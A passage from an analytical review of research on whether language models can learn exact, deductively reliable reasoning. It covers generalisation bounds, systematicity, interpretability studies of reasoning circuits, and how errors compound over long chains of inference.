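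Van den Broeck answered "No, already 99% accurate" when addressing whether bigger transformers would solve the problem. He seems to mean that a model with near-perfect accuracy on its training distribution has little left to gain from learning the real algorithm. He was talking about direct answers in a small artificial world, and the success of written-out steps shows how much the form of the task matters.

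### How much the bounds prove

The general theorem shows that every method fails on *some* rule when data are scarce, but that rule need not be the one we care about. György and colleagues accept this, noting that a method which ignores the data and always returns "at least as large" learns that rule exactly. The theorem about symmetric methods does prove failure on the specific rule, but only for methods that start without preferences. A pretrained language model has many preferences, and doesn't treat "0" and "1" as interchangeable. Whether its preferences favour valid inference is an empirical question that neither theorem covers.

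The bounds also assume random examples, but a good teacher chooses examples deliberately. To explain the difference between "at least as large" and "larger", a teacher would use a tie. György and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin method can recover any linear classifier on d digits exactly from a set of at most 2d + 2 examples chosen for that classifier. For a pair of 20-digit numbers, that is at most 82 examples. In Angluin's setting, the learner can question the teacher, and could ask about 7 and 7 to find out which of the two rules applies.

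However, a teaching set has to suit both the rule and the training method. György and colleagues expect a multilayer network to do very poorly with those 82 examples. They note that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, which may be infeasible to compute. A language model must also learn the language in which people pose the problems, so its developers can control only part of its training data.

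György and colleagues consider whether the current practice of finding failures and adding data might, over years, produce a teaching set, or at least make errors too rare to matter in practice. They reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable where one could be catastrophic, and that progress would be faster if researchers said openly that exactness was the goal.

The hardest objection to answer is that exactness is difficult to verify. Even for two 20-digit binary numbers, testing every input would take about 1.1 trillion tests. György and colleagues hope that formal methods will help, and observe that a method can produce exact solutions whether or not anyone can confirm it. That is true, but verification still matters for deductive reliability, because if nobody can show that a model is exact, its users have no more assurance than its test scores give them.

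### Networks that provably learn an algorithm

Several recent results show that training can produce exact algorithms under suitable conditions. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) breaks binary addition into small local instructions, such as how to handle one pair of digits or pass on a carry. Each instruction becomes one training example. The trained network runs in a loop, updating the digits and rounding its output after each pass so that small errors don't accumulate.

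For two 10-digit binary numbers, this takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million possible pairs. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that the average of enough such networks will, with high probability, carry out the algorithm exactly. They prove the same for multiplication and for an instruction from which a programmer can build any computation.

The proof concerns two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, which no real network reaches. The examples are also a teaching set, since whoever writes them must already know the algorithm. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach to networks that process graphs, but limits the number of connections per node and, for some algorithms, the number of nodes.

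*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trains a transformer with much less help, using reinforcement learning that rewards only its final answers on a task that requires following a chain of links. In one experiment, the trained model solved every test example, including some more complex than any in training, by following the chain step by step. The theory behind the result requires the training data to include some simple cases.

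### Inputs of any length

Addition has infinitely many possible inputs, so an exact adder must handle numbers longer than any in its training data. Researchers call this ability length generalisation, and making a model larger doesn't guarantee it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Training on 30-digit numbers did generalise to 60-digit ones.

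Theorists have long known that some rules are learnable "in the limit", meaning that with ever longer examples the learner eventually settles on the right rule. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) points out that such a result doesn't specify how long the examples must be. A developer would want a formula that gives, for models of a given size, a length N such that any model that is right about every input up to length N is right about all inputs.

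Yang and colleagues prove that no such formula exists for a standard mathematical model of transformers in which the precision of some calculations grows with the length of the text. Two layers are enough for the proof, which depends on equations that ask for whole-number solutions:

1. For any equation of this kind, one can build a two-layer transformer that accepts some text if the equation has a solution and rejects every text if it doesn't.
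2. Suppose we could compute N. We could then run the transformer on every text up to length N. If it rejected them all, it would agree so far with a transformer that rejects everything, and would therefore agree with it always. Either way, we would know whether the equation has a solution.
3. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no algorithm can compute N.

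Yang and colleagues do find a bound for transformers that, like real computers, store numbers with fixed precision. Training texts whose length is exponential in the size of the target rule are sufficient, and in the worst case at least one text must be that long.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives a related result for fixed-precision transformers without explicit information about word positions. If two of them agree on every text up to a certain length C, they agree on every text. Such a model can add to its record of the text but can't erase anything, so it passes through a limited number of states and never returns to an earlier one. The same is true of two models running side by side, so if any text can make them disagree, one no longer than C can.

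That is a worst-case guarantee, but it requires agreement on *every* text up to length C. With a random sample of texts, Henry and colleagues can guarantee only a low average error on longer random texts. Their formula also shows why long examples can be more useful than many short ones. With a two-letter alphabet and a C of 20, training on texts of at most 20 letters multiplies the required number of samples by about a million, because very few of those texts reveal the relevant behaviour. Training on texts of up to 60 letters reduces that factor to almost 1.

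For a model with the dimensions of today's large language models, the formula for C gives a length with hundreds of digits. Nobody could run that test, and a model could pass it only by being correct on every shorter input. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) objects to such theories because they typically show that the learned model matches the true rule on all inputs, which actual language models generally do not.

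### From a trained network to a proof

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives the most complete example of exact learning so far, and its guarantee doesn't rely on test scores. Its small networks operate on a grid of symbols. At each step, a network reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The networks learned from recordings of a program doing schoolbook arithmetic. The recordings showed what the program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

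Papazov and colleagues trained networks on 25 recordings of binary addition with numbers of at most three digits. Several of these networks could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tried. For decimal addition, the successful networks trained on 250 recordings added two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of 9s and got all 50,070,010 steps right.

The training data did not guarantee this outcome. Papazov and colleagues constructed a false adder that matches the real one on every pair of numbers up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the real algorithm, and some of the networks were large enough to represent it. Yet five of the six training set-ups that used these larger networks produced adders that passed the tests on long numbers. Training was evidently biased towards the general rule, though Papazov and colleagues can't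 yet explain this bias or say how dependable it is.

Even 50 million correct steps don't prove that a network adds exactly. Papazov and colleagues show that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such systems, a test length at which agreement would guarantee agreement on all inputs. So they examined the networks' internals instead. One of their methods records a network's internal states as it works and groups those that are close together. This produces a finite table specifying, for each group and symbol, what to write, where to move and which group comes next.

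The researchers then proved that the extracted tables add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and programs checked the finite parts. Other tables, from networks trained on recordings of just five programs, provably simulate every Turing machine that uses binary symbols. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and together those that use binary symbols can carry out any computation.

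The worst-case guarantee applies to the tables. Extending it to the networks requires assuming that their internal states will stay within the recorded pattern on every future input, which tests support but do not prove. The proofs also compare each table with a known algorithm. A language model that reasons in English has far more internal states, and nobody has written down the complete algorithm it should match.

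## Whether scale can bring about structural change

Papazov and colleagues' small networks learned a procedure for addition through training. Wu's premise that scale alone does not ensure deductive reliability depends partly on whether enlarging a language model can bring about a similar change.

### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to Wu

The premise comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) restate the central argument in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and argued that symbols explain it. If a mind stores the first thought as introduced(Ann, Bill, Claire), it already has the parts it needs to form introduced(Bill, Claire, Ann). It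 can also infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire" from the first thought by replacing "Ann" with "someone", and this works whatever the names are. A neural network could instead represent each sentence as a single pattern with no separate part for Ann. Its design would then not ensure that it can handle one sentence if it can handle the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of systematicity, and did not deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: a is related to a, a to b, b to a, and b to b. A speaker could get by with a list of the four, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences and nobody has just three. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by training a network on many small artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas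 reject the claim because, they argue, good behaviour does not explain systematicity. They also found that the network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training.

Defenders of neural networks, known as connectionists, replied in several ways. Paul Smolensky agreed that systematicity needs explaining and proposed that networks could represent structure by binding each element to its role. David Chalmers suggested in 1990 that patterns of activity could carry compositional structure without containing literal symbols. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a machine can compute with "John", "loves" and "Mary" without being able to represent every arrangement of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede this,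 but point out that a designer would have to add a special restriction to get such a machine, whereas making a network systematic at all takes ingenuity.

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why all human minds are systematic, and a network that happened to learn the right structure would not explain that. They would have said that it implemented a symbol system. Wu asks only whether a given system has the structure, so learned structure is enough. This makes Wu's position more plausible than theirs for language models, but also harder to test.

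### What Wu counts as structural change

Wu defines structural reorganisation functionally, solely by whether the representations end up with the four properties. On this definition, the premise is that adding parameters, data or computing power "without changing what the representations can do" will not make the properties appear. Taken literally, this is a tautology, because the properties depend on what the representations can do. The premise is informative only if it means that enlarging a model usually leaves the properties unchanged.

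Wu's third prediction, irreducibility under scaling, is more specific. If a system lacks the properties, then at any scale there should be deductive tasks, sufficiently new and sufficiently long, on which it does no better than a system that relies on familiar patterns. Wu names two results that would count against the theory:

- A scaled-up system, without structural reorganisation, reasons robustly about entirely new logical structures in chains of any length.
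- Future systems stop making the predicted kinds of errors while remaining purely statistical and without structural reorganisation.

The prediction comes with a second, more architectural definition, under which reorganisation is a change in the operations and data structures that determine how a system encodes, stores and transforms information. "Merely" changing the number of parameters or the volume of training data does not count. This fits awkwardly with the functional definition, because training changes a transformer's weights but not the kinds of operation it performs. If the weights are not part of the architecture, training can never reorganise a transformer, which contradicts the functional definition. If they are, any training run might reorganise it, including one that differs from the last only in being longer.

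The phrase "chains of any length" also sets a standard that no physical machine can meet, because memory is finite. Even a machine with all four properties will fail on a long enough problem, and no finite set of tests can show that a system would succeed at every length. A fairer version of the prediction would specify a range of lengths that a system with the right structure and the same memory could handle.

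### The circularity objection

If a larger model solves deductive problems that its predecessor could not, Wu can say that it has undergone structural reorganisation, and if it fails, Wu can say that it has not. If success at deduction is the only sign of reorganisation, then no result could count against Wu's premise. Wu describes two results that would refute it, but both require a system that succeeded without reorganising, and someone would have to establish that it hadn't reorganised.

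Wu's assessment of current models is open to this objection. Wu infers that today's models lack the four properties because they make certain errors, such as content effects and lower accuracy on longer problems, and then uses the missing structure to explain those same errors.

To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need a measure of structure that does not depend on whether the model solves deductive problems correctly. They would need to define each structural property in advance and measure it in models of several sizes before comparing the results with scores on new deductive problems. If models that measured low on structure kept solving unfamiliar problems, that would be evidence against the claim that a high rate of valid inferences does not guarantee reliability. If simply making models larger regularly raised the measure, the claim could still be true, but it would apply to few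 real models.

The measure could be behavioural, as long as it uses a different task. For example, researchers could test whether a model distinguishes "all A are B" from "all B are A" in short questions, and use the result to predict its performance on long proofs. But Kripke's problem limits what a model's answers alone can show, so evidence from inside the network is especially valuable.

### Measuring structure separately from success

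In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for symbols inside the 70-billion-parameter model Llama3-70B. They gave it two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. In the pattern ABB, the third word repeats the second, so after "cup hat hat" and "sun leg leg", the model should complete "pen key" with "key". In the pattern ABA, the third word repeats the first, so it should answer "pen". With randomly chosen words, the model was right 95% of the time.

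The researchers traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. Early heads mark each word as an A or a B according to which other word it matches. Middle heads predict whether an A or a B comes next, and late heads look up the word that currently has that role. Switching off the highest-ranked heads in any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off the least relevant heads instead had this effect only when nearly all of them were off. The roles weren't perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads' output also carried traces of the particular words.

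Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, developed a way to measure this kind of finding. They trained small transformers on similar patterns and averaged each network's internal activity at the third word, separately for ABA and ABB examples. As the network processed a new ABA example, they subtracted the ABA average from its activity and added the ABB average. If the network stores the rule as a separate, reusable piece, its answer should switch from "pen" to "key" even though the input is unchanged. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer switches.

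A network could score well and still have a flip rate near zero. In one experiment, Li and Webb restricted some words to the A role during training and others to the B role. The networks were almost always right on new problems of the same kind, whether all the words were restricted or none were. But the flip rate was 98% with no words restricted and close to zero with all of them restricted. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained with every word restricted failed when the researchers swapped the roles.

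Li and Webb's results also bear on whether scale can produce structure. Raising the number of training examples from 200 to 100,000 raised the flip rate from near zero to 100%. Some networks with small vocabularies had a flip rate of 5% or less when they first reached 95% accuracy, but the rate rose sharply after much longer training. The networks' size and design stayed the same, so more data and computation were enough to produce the change.

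However, variety seems to matter more than quantity. With 100 words and two million training examples in each case, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. Variety and quantity are hard to separate in practice, because developers who collect more text usually get more varied text too, but a defender of the premise could still say that the useful change was in the kind of data. The larger limitation is that completing "pen key" is not deduction, and the flip rate measures only one piece of structure.

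### Smolensky's proposal, tested on a language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested Smolensky's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn on trained networks. Smolensky is one of the authors. The problem that his proposal solves is easy to show with small vectors. Let "cats" be (1, 0) and "dogs" be (0, 1). A network that simply added its words together would represent both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" as (1, 1), leaving out the verb. Smolensky's solution gives each role a vector too, say (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. It multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the role's vector, which produces a grid, and then adds up the grids:

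- cats as subject + dogs as object = [1 0; 0 1]
- dogs as subject + cats as object = [0 1; 1 0]

The two sentences now have different representations built from the same parts. Real networks use vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, and McCoy and colleagues also allow for the vectors being stretched and rotated, so the structure isn't visible in the raw numbers.

They fitted representations of this form to those that GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, produced during six tasks involving arithmetic, syllogisms, computer code and grammar. Then they replaced the model's own representations of each problem with the fitted ones. On each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. They could also edit single parts of a representation. After they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in the model's representation of "The economists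 stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the output changed as intended 90.3% of the time.

GPT-OSS was right about only 76% of the syllogisms, so a model can keep track of which word plays which role and still get many deductions wrong. Its errors are therefore poor evidence that it lacks compositional structure. However, Wu says that deduction requires the properties to be *fully* satisfied, and McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks realise symbol systems only approximately. They base this partly on the failed edits, though some of those failures may be due to imperfect editing. Their other evidence comes from a separate network they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's representation of the final full stop. It got 71% exactly right from the real representations and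 96% from the fitted ones, as if the fitted version were a cleaner copy of the same structure.

Wu could take this as confirmation that language models only approximate the required structure. But the theory is testable only if Wu says, before seeing the model's scores, how close an approximation is close enough.

### Circuits for deduction

A circuit is a set of components in a network that together carry out a task. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, searched for one in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. They gave the model unfinished arguments of the same form as the whale argument, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and compared the probability it assigned to C, the correct completion, with the probability it assigned to B.

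Some early heads raise B's score because B followed "all A are" the first time. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and one head in the eleventh layer then lowers B's score. Later heads carry this information to the end of the text, where C gets the highest score. Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and say that it differs from how an expert would apply a rule of inference. The circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the model's performance on lettered syllogisms, but it was no longer sufficient when the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond."

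The experiment also suggests that size can matter. In the Pythia family, whose models share their training data, the patterns were erratic at 70 million and 160 million parameters but stable at 410 million and 1 billion. A stable pattern did not guarantee success, since the 410-million model preferred the right letter 99% of the time but the 1-billion model did so only 30% of the time. More parameters seem to have helped a mechanism form, but either the largest model used it poorly or something else interfered with it.

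GPT-2 Medium was likewise right only 67% of the time on the whale argument's form. Across 15 valid forms, its accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, and the circuit met all of the researchers' conditions in only four of those forms. The researchers did not test invalid arguments. A mechanism that drops the repeated word and keeps the other one might also complete "All whales are mammals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all whales are" with "dogs", and finding the circuit doesn't rule that out.

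In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied newer models that write out several steps. Their problems list facts, such as "M is true", and rules, such as "If M then N". At each step the model must choose a premise, decide whether to add another, and choose a rule. The researchers made pairs of problems that differed in a detail affecting one of these choices, and transferred the activity of individual heads from one problem to the other. If transferring a head's activity moves the model towards the other problem's answer, that head matters for the choice.

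In five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, about 3% of the heads accounted for nearly all of the effect on choosing premises and rules, and for roughly 60–85% of the effect on deciding when to stop adding premises. Nguyen and colleagues then switched off the most important heads for all three choices, again about 3% of the total. Before this, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Afterwards, accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas switching off the same number of random heads did far less damage. The models often went on writing in the correct format:

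| Model | Correct format, lettered problems | Correct steps within those answers | Correct format, ProofWriter | Correct format, ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0.3% | 44.0% | 15.8% |
| phi-4 | 100% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

In one problem from ProntoQA, an established collection of deduction problems, phi-4 was given the fact that Rex is a jompus and the rule that each numpus is fruity. With the heads switched off, it cited that rule and concluded that Rex is a numpus, which doesn't follow, but then correctly added "numpus" to its list of known facts. So writing in the format of a proof is at least partly separate from choosing the right step. Qwen3-4B is the exception because it lost the format as well, and Qwen3-8B often lost it on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, another established collection.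 Nguyen and colleagues suggest that in Qwen3-4B the same heads may also handle the format. They also warn that switching heads off can put a network into an abnormal state, which could cause some of the damage.

### What a located circuit can establish

These experiments are evidence against the idea that language models judge every argument only by its overall resemblance to familiar ones, but they fall far short of a worst-case guarantee. Llama-3.1-8B got about half its steps wrong even though the heads that Nguyen and colleagues found were intact. A circuit study identifies the components that matter, on average, for the inputs tested. On other inputs, the same components might apply an unsound rule, or other components might override them, as seems to happen in GPT-2 Medium when the premises are false.

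New combinations of familiar parts are a particular concern. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject and often made errors when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations in its training data.

To prove that a circuit makes a model reliable on some kind of input, researchers would need an exact description of what the circuit computes, a proof that this computation is valid for every input of that kind, and a proof that the rest of the network never interferes. Papazov and colleagues produced the first two for their small adders, but not the third. Nobody has produced even the first two for a language model's deductions.

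### Reinforcement learning, written steps and tools

Whether recent progress in language models is evidence against the premise depends on what counts as scale. Under Wu's functional definition, reinforcement learning counts as structural change if it gives a model the four properties, but it does not necessarily do so. The language model DeepSeek-R1 began checking its own work during reinforcement learning. Wu discusses this case and argues that sophisticated heuristics for checking are not the same as the properties. That may be right, but Wu's evidence is again that the model still makes the predicted errors. It would be more informative to run studies like those of Li and Webb on a model before and after reinforcement learning.

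A chain of thought is harder to classify. It uses more computing power without changing the weights, which sounds like scale. But it also lets the model store intermediate results, and Wu's architectural definition covers how a system stores and transforms information. György and colleagues' experiment with written steps suggests that this kind of extra computation can change the procedure a system uses to reach its answer, even if each pass through the network works as before.

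When a language model uses tools, whether its structure has changed depends on what counts as the system. Sending proofs to a proof checker does not change the model's representations, so the model itself has not reorganised. The model and the checker together have a new component that applies explicit rules, but it is unclear from Wu's definitions which of the two systems to assess.

If all three methods count as structural change, the claim that scale is insufficient applies only to enlarging models without them. It could then be true but have little bearing on today's chatbots, whose developers combine larger models with reinforcement learning and written steps. If the methods count as scale, the claim is much bolder, and results such as GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores with more written reasoning count against it. These results don't refute it, because the same model did much worse on the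 longest reworded problems. Comparing performance across problem lengths is therefore a better way to distinguish a system that follows valid rules from one that only approximates them.

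## Whether errors compound over long chains of inference

Wu's argument from validity also covers long chains of inference. A system that gets each step right with probability 0.95 completes twenty steps without an error only about 36% of the time, whereas a proof made of valid steps is valid at any length. Wu therefore predicts that any system without the four properties will get worse at a compounding rate as problems get longer.

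### Where the formula comes from

1. The chance that the first step is correct is p.
2. If the second step also has chance p of being correct whenever the first one is, the chance that both are correct is p × p.
3. Repeating this for n steps gives pⁿ.

Small changes in p make a large difference to long chains:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Length at which the chance drops below 50% |
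|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,932 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the formula, which people usually cite as bad news for language models. If each step is independently correct with probability p, the chance of an error-free chain falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, therefore lets a model complete chains about ten times as long at the same success rate.

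The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all steps are equally reliable and that the reasoner never repairs a mistake. Without independence, we can infer very little from an average accuracy of 95% per step about how many twenty-step chains are valid. As many as 95% of the chains could be valid if all the errors fell in the other 5%, but none would be if every chain contained exactly one bad step.

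If errors are independent, a chain with a given average accuracy per step is less likely to be fully valid when some steps are less reliable than others. Ten steps that are each valid 95% of the time have about a 60% chance of all being valid. If nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average is still 95%, but the chance drops to 50%.

Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of an error-free chain is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each factor is the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. This product stays high in very long chains only if the factors approach 1 quickly. For example, if the risk of error starts at 5% and halves with each step, the risks add up to less than 10%, so more than 90% of chains are error-free however long they are.

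Wu writes that genuine deduction does not degrade with chain length. That is true of sound rules, but not of the people and machines that apply them. A calculator that averages one bit flip per million operations has a 37% chance of completing a million operations without one. So a decline in accuracy over longer chains shows that a system makes errors, but not whether they are malfunctions or the result of a process that ignores validity.

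### What Wu's two sources found

Wu cites two studies as evidence of compounding error. The earlier one, Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), introduced the ProntoQA problems and used them to test GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. In a typical problem, the premises are that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores, that carnivores are not herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals, and the question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Most problems used false statements or invented words such as "wumpus", so that the models could not rely on facts about animals learned in training. A program translated every line of the models' reasoning into logic and checked whether it followed.

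In the five-step problems with invented words, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid by the rule the examples used, and 5.9% were invalid. If invalid steps occurred independently at that rate, about 26% of five-step proofs would contain at least one. But Saparov and He found that when the largest model's proofs failed, the first departure from the correct proof was usually a valid step that didn't help reach the conclusion. For instance, after establishing that Fae is a carnivore, the model might conclude that Fae is a mammal, which is true but irrelevant to the proof. It then often failed to return to the correct proof, and sometimes wrote an invalid step later.

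Saparov and He conclude that the model's main weakness was planning the proof. This only weakly supports Wu, because a chain of valid steps towards the wrong conclusion is still deduction. The model's accuracy fell to chance on five-step problems whose premises came in the reverse of the order needed, but a poor choice among valid steps could explain much of that drop. Some correct proofs also contained misleading or invalid steps, so the assumption that errors are never repaired did not hold. The proofs had at most five steps, which is a short range for testing a claim about long chains.

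Wu's other source is *DeduCE* (2025), in which Pandey, Dubey and colleagues tested models on school arithmetic. They used a language model to turn each problem's solution into a short program, changed the numbers, and ran the program to get the correct value at every step. They then gave the model under test the first few correct steps and checked whether it reached the right value one to five steps later. This separates the number of premises the model must read from the number of steps it must take.

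Of 1,000 problems, 165 passed the researchers' quality checks for all six models. On the versions with new numbers, the share of correct values fell by 15–30% between one step and five steps. Giving the models more premises made little difference. Arithmetic mistakes were more common than logical ones and carried over into later steps.

This fits Wu's prediction better than the ProntoQA results do. If compounding explained the whole fall, per-step accuracy would be roughly 91% to 96%. Pandey and colleagues also report that the models scored a constant 100% on the original problems, and take the contrast as a sign of memorisation. However, they had kept only problems whose original versions the models answered correctly, so the perfect score at least partly resulted from this selection.

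Neither study tests whether success falls as pⁿ. Pandey and colleagues summarised the decline with a straight line, which over five steps is almost the same as the compounding curve. At 95% per step, if the two agree at the first and fifth steps, they differ at the third by less than half a percentage point, a gap too small to detect with 165 problems. Wu acknowledges that nobody has specifically tested the shape of the curve.

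### Long tasks with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had more than a 50% chance of making an error within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

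Larger models carried out considerably more steps before failing, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. This is evidence that scale can improve the execution of a known procedure. It is compatible with Wu's view, since Wu expects scale to raise success rates.

Accuracy per step declined as the task went on, whereas the simple formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

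The harm from length can lower the chance of an error-free chain, but self-conditioning cannot, because that chance depends only on how the model performs after a correct history. Self-conditioning matters after the first mistake, when it makes further mistakes more likely and recovery harder.

Making models larger did not remove self-conditioning, but models trained to reason in writing before answering were not affected by their earlier mistakes. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it answered directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By the formula, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps requires an error rate of about one in 3,000 per step. Wu's 95% is therefore well below the accuracy that some models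 had already reached on simple steps in 2025.

### Are only a few steps decisive?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the formula treats every part of an answer as equally important. They apply it to tokens rather than steps. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts, which doesn't match the long, coherent answers that models write. Citing earlier measurements, they argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text and that the rest become easier to predict as text accumulates. They propose a formula with two error rates:

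P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k of the n tokens are "key" tokens with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower error rate, e_non. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always right, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%.

Whether this avoids compounding depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the length of the answer. If 9% of tokens are always key, an answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 of them and about a 0.01% chance of being correct, so reliability still declines exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that k grows more slowly than the text or stops growing, in which case long answers could be nearly as reliable as short ones. But the measurements they cite give the share of tokens that are key and don't show that this share shrinks in longer texts. They describe their work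 as a synthesis, not a derivation, and note that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same set of problems.

This objection is also weaker for proofs. A wrong synonym in an essay usually does no harm, but Arbuzov and colleagues themselves count logical operators among the key tokens. If a proof's conclusion depends on every line, the number of decisive steps grows with the number of lines. Among proofs, the objection applies best to those with redundant parts or a lot of explanatory text between inferences.

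### Repairing mistakes

A reasoner that catches some of its mistakes can complete longer chains correctly than the formula predicts. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected wrong solutions to school mathematics problems from three older models and asked each model to verify and correct its own. The models fixed between 17% and 29% of them, though the lowest figure comes from only 30 errors. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 fixed 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. Li tested only solutions that were already wrong, so the results don't show how often the same request would turn a correct solution into a wrong one.

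Correcting some errors lowers the error rate, but the remaining errors still compound. Suppose a reasoner gets 5% of its steps wrong but corrects 29% of those errors before they affect later steps. Its effective error rate is then about 3.6%, and its chance of completing twenty steps correctly is 49% instead of 36%. To stay reliable as chains grew longer, it would have to correct an ever larger share of its errors.

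### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how far AI models can get on long tasks is based on time rather than the number of steps. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) estimates that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

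Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty about human completion times. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in those times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

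The repeated doubling of time horizons counts against any claim that compounding errors set a fixed limit on how long a task language models can complete. It is weaker evidence about deduction, because an hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of inferences, and a model that writes software can run it and retry if it fails. Horizons are also measured at a modest success rate. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, a ten-hour horizon at 50% would mean a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. Real failures may not follow that pattern, but the calculation shows that a model with a long horizon can still be far from dependable.

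### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) addressed compounding errors directly. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 (1,048,575) moves. They cite earlier work in which the best reasoning models of the time usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with more.

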